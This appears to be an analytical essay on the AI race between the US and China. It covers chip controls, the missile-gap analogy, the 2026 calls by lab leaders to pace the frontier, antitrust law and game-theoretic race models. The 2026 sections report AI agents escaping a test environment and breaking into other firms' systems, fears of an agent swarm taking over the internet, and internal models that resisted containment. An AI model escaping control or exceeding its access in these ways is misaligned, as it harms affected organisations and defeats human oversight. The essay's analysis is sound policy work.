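Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the research organisation RAND played an important part in spreading the idea. Open Philanthropy funded both, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. WIRED traced key work on the 2022 chip controls to a few people who had worked at CSET or the White House science office, including Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny. Matheny had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. None of these people had an obvious financial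 interest in the controls. Chhabra later joined Anthropic, but a company that wants strict controls would naturally hire someone who had worked on them.

Two widely read essays of 2024 came from inside the industry. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that democracies build powerful AI quickly while denying rivals the chips to do so, and credited the idea to a RAND draft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that the free world's survival depended on beating China to superintelligence. He then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres, and it grew to more than $1.5 billion. The fund is little evidence of whether he believed the essay, since a cynic would make the same investments as a sincere believer.

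In the sentence that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh blames "US-associated actors" for the story of a race to superintelligence. That claim is easier to defend than one that blames only companies, because it also covers the think tanks, the foundation and the officials. Washington would probably have feared losing its lead to China even without the companies. But it is much harder to see why officials would have come to believe in a race for AGI in particular without the wider circle of people who expected AGI soon.

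### An industry that disagrees about China

Anthropic wants tight limits on selling chips to China, while Nvidia wants to sell them there, so it is hard to treat the industry as a single lobby. Each company's position suits its own business, since chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and take customers away from Nvidia.

Nvidia's position also shows that not every tech leader promotes the race. Huang told CNN in 2025 that he didn't think it really mattered "who gets there first", a remark that Woodhouse attributes to Huang's wish to sell as many chips as possible. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed stricter controls as well. Sacks warns that the United States will lose its place as the leading country if it loses the AI race, but he also wants to let Chinese companies buy all but Nvidia's newest chips.

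The history of the chip export controls is consistent with officials choosing which companies to listen to. Biden's team adopted the controls in October 2022, a few weeks after Nvidia, the world's most important AI chipmaker, had told investors that an earlier licence requirement might cost it $400 million of sales in a single quarter. Nvidia lost that argument, but it started to win after the 2024 election, when people with views like those of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, got jobs in the White House. Huang had been no less interested in the Chinese market in 2022.

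Commercial interests also changed. Phenomenal World argues that by 2025 American tech companies had gained all they could from restricting hardware and began to look for customers abroad. That would explain why the Trump administration started to talk about exporting an "American AI technology stack". Huang's personal lobbying probably influenced when Trump reversed the ban on the H20 chip, but Trump's eagerness for a trade deal would also have pushed him to reverse it.

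### The missile gap

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder argues that great powers often overreach because a few groups at home gain a lot from arms or expansion, while everyone else pays a little. These groups have a motive to exaggerate foreign threats, and they often know more about the subject than the public. No group can win alone, so they trade support, and the country ends up doing more than most of them wanted. Some eventually believe their own exaggerations, which Snyder calls blowback. He expects democracies to correct themselves better than states run by a cartel of such groups, because voters can object to paying.

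The missile gap of the late 1950s shows how this works. After Sputnik, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Air Force, which wanted money for missiles and bombers, gave higher figures than the Army and Navy. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, got some of his alarming numbers from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who had become an executive at Convair, which built the Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four, fewer than the United States.

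A contractor helped spread the alarm, but an armed service, a senator and a presidential candidate did more, and each had something to gain. Nikita Khrushchev added to it by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. If AI follows the same pattern, company leaders and politicians could each have found the idea of a race with China useful and repeated it until it seemed obvious, without either side fooling the other.

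Part of Snyder's theory fits AI well. Investors who oppose regulation, contractors who sell to the Pentagon and developers who need electricity have all benefited from the same story about China. Voters have also resisted, as Snyder would expect in a democracy. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, asked Trump in May 2026 to have powerful models tested before release. In a poll that month, 79% of Republican voters agreed, though the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned it, campaigns for regulation. The theory fits the chip controls less well, because Anthropic and Nvidia can't both get what they want and so have little to trade.

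AI companies also lack better information about the adversary, which Snyder's groups usually have. The companies know more than anyone about what their models can do, but US intelligence agencies probably know more about China, which may be why Altman's pitch didn't impress them in 2017. Officials can check an exaggeration about China more easily than one about the technology, though satellite photos can't show them what China's leaders intend to do about AGI.

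Kennedy didn't cancel the build-up when the missile gap turned out to be imaginary, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union eventually responded with a build-up of its own, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The story of an AI race could also help create a real one if it makes Chinese officials more competitive or weakens those who favour caution. When the White House published its Action Plan during an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025, Samm Sacks heard a Chinese participant complain that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

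## What happened in 2026 when company leaders asked to slow down

If company leaders drive the race, it should slow down when they decide it should. During 2026 the heads of four leading US developers (Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk) said publicly that they favoured a slower pace, and the US government mostly refused to help. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether company leaders drive the race, but it is a messy one because the four men asked for different things and nobody can see how fast they would have gone otherwise.

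### From Davos to the summer

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Hassabis said that "a slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting" might be good, so that society could get AI right. Amodei agreed that it "would be better for the world". On another panel, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he answered, "I think so." Both men added that they couldn't do it alone. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer to slow down but none will go first. The same issue reported that Altman was meeting Middle Eastern investors for a funding round of more than $50 billion and that Anthropic was about to raise over $10 billion. A chief executive gives up almost nothing by offering to stop if the whole world does, so the Davos remarks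 prove little.

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

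In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said on a podcast that it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". Accounts differ on how much work OpenAI stopped as a result. Semafor reported that it had stopped training the model involved. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the model as a research prototype that it had deactivated and closed to researchers. The law firm Holland & Knight describes a broader pause that covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and work on OpenAI's next flagship, Astra.

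OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so any pause in work on it lasted weeks rather than months. But a leading developer had briefly stopped part of its work after an embarrassing accident, without a law, a treaty or a promise from any competitor. This showed that one company could do, for a short time, what company leaders often say no company can do alone.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington*, and 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

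The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They were thinking mainly of "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to have the option later.

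Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the staff who signed were hardly defying their bosses. But some signers wanted to go further than the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

Zuckerberg disagreed, even though his chief scientist had signed. In The Wall Street Journal, he objected to leaving superintelligence in the hands of a few institutions and found the public debate surprisingly gloomy, Semafor reported. He had already warned against letting a single company or government control AI, so he probably didn't come up with the argument just to oppose a slowdown. The argument also suits his company, which is trying to catch up.

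Some politicians asked for a slowdown before most chief executives did. On 4 September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to "immediately" set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their letter shows that politicians were not united against the idea, although state legislators can't negotiate with China or suspend federal antitrust law.

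### Amodei's essay and its backers

Within days of the release of OpenAI's flagship, Astra, its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a debate inside OpenAI about how fast the race can safely go. The timing of Pachocki's statement seems odd unless he thought OpenAI would have to keep up with its rivals regardless of his own views.

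*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that the agents in the July incident had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of that kind could take over the entire internet. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time, but he argued that even one or two extra years would now greatly reduce the risk.

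His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

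In September, Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which was to let outside evaluators watch it. Amodei had a fair reason for starting there, since no company will respect a speed limit for long if it can't tell whether the others do. But evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves, so any slowdown depended on other people. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position is most attractive to whoever is in front.

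Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed "variations" of the proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk replied "Dario is right", which did not commit him to any particular policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. He then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would hardly affect the race, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

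Altman soon said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but he also wrote that pacing is not stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*). Microsoft's Nadella indicated that he agreed. Meta's Alexandr Wang said that alignment could become "the gating factor for scaling as we get closer to the frontier" (The Tribune, *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*). Wang was describing a limit that Meta might reach later, which is easier to accept than one that applies now.

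Huang dismissed the risks as overblown. He sells chips to nearly everyone in the race, so a slowdown would cost him money more directly than it would most of the people calling for one.

### Washington's answer

Trump refused the next day, telling reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He accepted that the government could "put guardrails", but complained about "negative forces" that were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he called the warnings "a hoax" while speaking by phone to a conference where Huang was on stage.

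He also asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump took the apparent lack of precedent to show that they couldn't be serious, but it could just as well mean that they were unusually frightened. Companies sometimes ask for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves, but they don't usually ask for rules that would bankrupt them.

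Trump cited China as his reason, but he also had possible economic and political reasons. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and the midterm elections were seven weeks away.

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress couldn't impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", but he didn't object to companies slowing down by themselves. "If they want to slow that down, that's fine," he said, according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. He later told reporters that the companies could regulate themselves and didn't need the government to tell them to slow down, according to the Greek news site Insider.

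On 15 September, Bessent told a House committee that the laboratories wanted a liability exemption and shouldn't get one, because the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He seems to have conflated two requests. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* notes that Amodei's essay asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes Bessent still telling the companies a week later, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility."

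At the same hearing, Bessent said the administration had spent six months on a framework to accelerate AI innovation with safeguards and wanted "the optimal growth rate", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. In an October interview with Axios, summarised by the Egyptian news site El Balad, he said that executives who call for a slowdown should slow down and that the United States couldn't let the Chinese overtake it.

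These positions are hard to reconcile. If a slower pace would let China overtake the United States, it would do so whether Congress ordered the slowdown or Altman and Amodei chose it. An official who feared that outcome should have urged them to keep going. Johnson and Bessent told them to go ahead and slow down, which suggests they either didn't expect the companies to do it or worried more about regulation than about losing the lead.

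Beijing didn't welcome the essay either. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The reaction is understandable, since Amodei wanted to keep US chip controls while the two countries negotiated. But later in September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, and Bessent described plans for a system for warning each other about serious incidents.

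On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee it all. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Zuckerberg and Huang signed beside Amodei and Musk, which they could do comfortably because none of the four promises limits anyone's speed. Trump made that clear at the ceremony, saying "You're going to have a winner and a loser," according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. He had accepted a version of Amodei's first step but ignored the second.

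### Sacks's challenge and antitrust law

David Sacks replied sharply to Amodei and Altman in a post on 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote. He said that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

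Sacks was not a neutral judge, since he invests in the industry and told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". But much of his challenge is hard to answer, because no law obliges a company to train its next model quickly. He also argued that slowing down would be good business, since a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to enormous claims and customers don't want unpredictable products. If he is right, OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down somewhat to make their products more reliable without help from the federal government.

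The companies' main answer is competition. The employees who signed the July statement cited "intense competitive pressure", and a developer that slows alone may lose customers, researchers and eventually its influence over the others. Sacks thinks this can't apply to OpenAI and Anthropic because they are so far ahead. Yet they may be well ahead of everyone else but not of each other, in which case each still risks losing ground to the other by slowing alone. Anthropic promises in its current policy to delay when it has a significant lead, and OpenAI is too close for that to apply.

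The obvious solution is for the two to agree to slow down, but antitrust law could make such an agreement illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Holland & Knight expects the choice between these two approaches to determine whether any pacing agreement is legal. A court could well see a promise to improve products more slowly as a limit on output, and if the agreement had no other purpose, a safety justification probably wouldn't make it legal.

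In an awkward precedent from 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its engineers had to avoid competitive bidding because cheap work would endanger the public. The judges held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that a trade body couldn't overrule it, even though they did not doubt that bad engineering kills people.

Holland & Knight suggests that an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, while each company sets its own timetable, would look very different to a court. That advice is useful for a company that wants to avoid legal trouble, but the legally safest agreement is one that doesn't slow any company down.

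In his post, Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended so that they could "form a cartel". A few lines later, he wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But their lawyers would warn two competitors against making such an agreement without an antitrust waiver.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on 15 September that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. The talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The same day, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption. "That sure sounds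 like moat digging," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Two senators had already proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about certain threats, but it would not cover an agreement between companies to slow down.

Three days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an order to stop. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that he knew the risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as a sign of intent.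 They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, since the four leaders endorsed different things and Musk didn't expect research to slow at all. But the suit gives some support to the companies' complaint about antitrust law. A chief executive who says "we will slow down if you will" now has to expect that a lawyer will quote it in court. Companies have less reason to worry about slowing down separately, because the law forbids agreements but lets each company set its own pace. So antitrust law helps explain why there was no joint slowdown in 2026, but it can't explain why the companies did so little on their own.

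### What the companies did next

Both leading companies released new flagship models in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, ranked Fable first and Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Neither company had promised to stop releasing models, so neither broke its word, but their September statements did not visibly change the release schedule.

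Releases are a crude measure of pace. A better one became available on 22 November, when OpenAI published the record of its pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next piece, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely pieces.

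METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown. To return to its earlier pace on this measure, OpenAI would have to slow down by about 86% (1 − 1/7). Sacks has complained that METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff, but the data came from OpenAI.

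The figures point to a speedup rather than a slowdown, with some qualifications. They come from one company and measure how well its models predict its own code. They also cover most of a year, so they might not reveal a modest slowdown since September. Moving faster also isn't the same as racing, because a company whose research has become seven times more productive could hold back a good deal and still speed up. Even so, Altman had said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and there is no sign in this record that it had.

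Two days after OpenAI published its data, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. Internal use would also make it harder for outsiders to see how fast a company was progressing.

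Both companies acted on 30 November. Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that companies be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure, which is a strange choice for a company that wants an easy rule, because OpenAI had just reported rapid improvement in perplexity.

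Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. The objection is serious, but arguments about how to measure capability can go on for years while everyone keeps training. Still, a year earlier it would have been hard to imagine the two companies publishing such figures in order to discuss a joint limit.

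On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. This is the clearest case of a company slowing down without an accident forcing it to. If Anthropic's loss is falling as fast as OpenAI's, six weeks now brings about as much progress as 42 weeks did at the old rate. The delay is only an announcement so far, and nobody can say yet whether Anthropic will use the time for safety or whether its next model will arrive any later than it otherwise would have.

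In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposed that legislation should include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He argued that a company can best pull its rivals towards better safety practices when it leads, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, and that this is a bad trade if the practices are inadequate.

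### Trapped, tactical or pushed by the state

Perhaps the leaders sincerely wanted to slow down but competition prevented them. This would explain why so many of their own researchers signed the July statement, and it is the best explanation of why the leaders kept asking for agreements, verification and rules that bind everyone. It explains less well why they did so little alone. In the simple game with made-up payoffs, a company that holds back by itself falls from 2 to 0, so it should never hold back alone. OpenAI's pause in the summer and Anthropic's six weeks suggest that a short delay does a company much less harm than that. If so, both companies could have delayed more often before November without serious harm. They also objected in June when the government restricted their models, although that was a clumsy order aimed at one company rather than the even-handed rule they say they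 want.

Sacks, Trump and Andrew Ferguson saw the calls to slow down as a commercial tactic. The timing supports their view. Anthropic had already filed draft papers for its share sale, and the two leading companies were asking for rules that might have kept their competitors behind them. But the calls brought the companies a lawsuit and a hostile regulator, and by the end of September they had won neither a waiver nor a binding rule on their rivals. They kept making proposals anyway. Amodei also told future shareholders that products like his might soon be able to take over the internet, a statement that could be used against Anthropic if it were sued after an accident. OpenAI put off its share sale, according to a headline in NDTV Profit, though it may have had other reasons. Nor does a commercial motive easily explain why Musk, whose company was not in the lead, also called for a slowdown,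 unless he hoped to catch up while the leaders paused.

A mix of sincere fear and commercial interest seems more likely than either alone. Someone can fear a technology and still prefer a remedy that keeps his own company ahead. Pacing, which Amodei promised would preserve commercial advantage, is such a remedy.

Alternatively, the government may have started to speed up the race. Trump rejected a slowdown within a day, his officials spoke of accelerating AI, and the head of the Federal Trade Commission discouraged the one kind of agreement that might have got OpenAI and Anthropic out of their dilemma. If the two companies would have slowed down together with the government's approval, then its refusal made the race faster. This effect grew during 2026 as more leaders said they were willing to slow down.

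This explanation can't account for the fact that nobody in government told the companies to continue. Sacks, Johnson and Bessent all told them they were free to slow down. No official is known to have threatened OpenAI over its summer pause, and Anthropic announced its delay without asking anyone. The timing doesn't fit either, because the acceleration METR measured began in early 2026, months before Trump turned down Amodei's plan. That acceleration also happened inside a private company's laboratory.

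## Who would have to be persuaded to slow down

By autumn 2026, most of the people who could slow the race were telling someone else to do it. Company leaders asked governments for rules, officials told company leaders they were free to stop, and both gave a rival as their reason for not going first. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps clarify this situation because anyone who builds a model has to state who is choosing, what each of them wants and what each believes about the others.

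### What the models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone. A team values winning at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

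Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or full safety if that is 1 or more. When μ is 1 and the enmity *e* is 1, two teams each choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%, and with five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

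In the model, disaster is more likely when every team knows every other team's capability. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, and the chance of disaster for the two hostile teams rises from 50% to 67%. This result is awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have begun to publish figures on how fast their models are improving. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and the two companies would need such figures to agree on a joint limit.

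Katzke and Futerman replace the teams with two states. For the sake of argument, they assume, as the case for racing does, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and care most about survival. A state that believed this would have reason to attack its rival's data centres before the rival finished. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the state that lost control of it, and a few people who did control it could overthrow their own government. Each state would therefore rather hold back, provided the other does too.

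In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance *p* that its rival will hold back is more than one in nine, because 10*p* is greater than 2*p* + (1 − *p*) once *p* exceeds 1/9. The payoffs are invented, though, and Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would choose to race. Suppose US officials are 90% sure they could control a superintelligence and see a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If they care only about national survival, they will build it, since a 10% risk of ruin is better than a 20% risk.

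*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, shows what separates these two situations. It assumes that one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and that being first is worth *A* and being second is worth *B*. Each country can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected cost *c*.

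Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than the expected damage, *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each accelerates whatever the other does. If it is smaller, they can both go slowly and neither has a reason to change. But it is also stable for both to accelerate, because a country that slows down alone still faces the expected damage and is less likely to win. With *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 1.8, so the two countries could cooperate if both expect damage greater than 1.8.

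Abraham and colleagues also model a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. As long as the prize outweighs the danger, cooperation becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, because the ordinary profits from AI along the way matter less. Root (2026) reaches a gloomier result in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In its one-shot game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, even though both economies would grow most if they cooperated.

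*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, includes a possibility that Abraham and colleagues leave out, which is that nobody builds AGI. If winning is worth *W* and a catastrophe does harm *D*, building alone is better than a joint pause only when the chance of catastrophe is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50% if the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. The post notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. By that reasoning, both should prefer a joint pause to winning alone, unless they value winning very highly.

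These models can't show whether companies or governments drive the race, because their builders chose the players in advance. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model could be companies or countries. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow, and that a country can always go faster by moving resources away from safety. Because they assume governments set the pace, their result isn't evidence that governments are the ones to persuade. A model of the actual race would need both companies that compete within a country and governments that compete across borders.

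### A worked example with companies and states

The following illustration, which uses made-up numbers, has both. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and losing to a rival who succeeds is worth 1 − *e*. Two careful rivals each win half the time. If only one cuts corners on safety, it always wins. A careful winner never causes a catastrophe, and a winner who cut corners avoids one with probability 0.8.

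For two US companies with *e* = 0.6, losing is worth 0.4. If both are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If only one cuts corners, it gets 0.8 and its careful rival gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If both cut corners, each gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

| A company's choice | Its rival is careful | Its rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Cut corners | 0.80 | 0.56 |

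This is a prisoner's dilemma. A company gains 0.1 by cutting corners if its rival is careful and 0.24 if its rival is careless, so both cut corners and end up with 0.56 instead of the 0.7 they would get if both were careful. A penalty of more than 0.24 for cutting corners would make being careful the better choice whatever the rival did. One national regulator could impose that penalty on both companies, so neither would have to trust the other.

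Now suppose their government fears a foreign rival so much that *e* = 1, which makes losing as bad as a catastrophe. It assigns probability *q* to the rival racing and 1 − *q* to the rival not trying to build AGI at all. If the rival is racing, the government gets 0 by restraining its own companies and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 by letting them cut corners. If the rival isn't racing, careful companies are certain to win, so the government gets 1 with restraint and 0.8 without it. Restraint is the better choice only if *q* is below one third, which is when 0.2(1 − *q*) is greater than 0.4*q*.

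So a government could agree with everything the companies say about safety and still refuse to restrain them because of what it believes about China. This is why evidence that Beijing has not made AGI a priority matters so much in Washington. But the threshold also depends on the chance of catastrophe and the government's hostility. If cutting corners led to catastrophe half the time instead of a fifth of the time, restraint would be the better choice up to *q* = 2/3. If the government were less hostile, with *e* = 0.6, restraint would be better up to about *q* = 0.45. Anyone who wants Washington to slow down can therefore argue that China isn't racing, that the danger is greater than officials think, or that losing would be bearable. The example also assumes a rival stronger than China is now, because a racer with far fewer chips wouldn't win every time.

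Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country can influence whether its opponent races, so a government that accelerates because it fears a race may help cause one.

If the foreign rival is competing but careful, trust alone won't keep the government from cheating, because it gets a payoff of 0.5 by restraining its companies and 0.8 by secretly letting them cut corners. But if the rival would notice in time and do the same, cheating would yield only 0.4, less than restraint. Two hostile governments could therefore keep an agreement if each could see what the other was doing.

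### Executives, employees and investors

Chief executives can act faster than anyone else, as Anthropic showed with its six-week delay. They can also change what their lobbyists ask for, which may matter more. On 30 November Amodei proposed laws that would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and would let the government block unsafe models. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

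Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bipartisan bill already in Congress and might have made it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei may have changed his mind since, or Anthropic may ask for less in private than he does in public. The next text its lobbyists hand out should show which is true.

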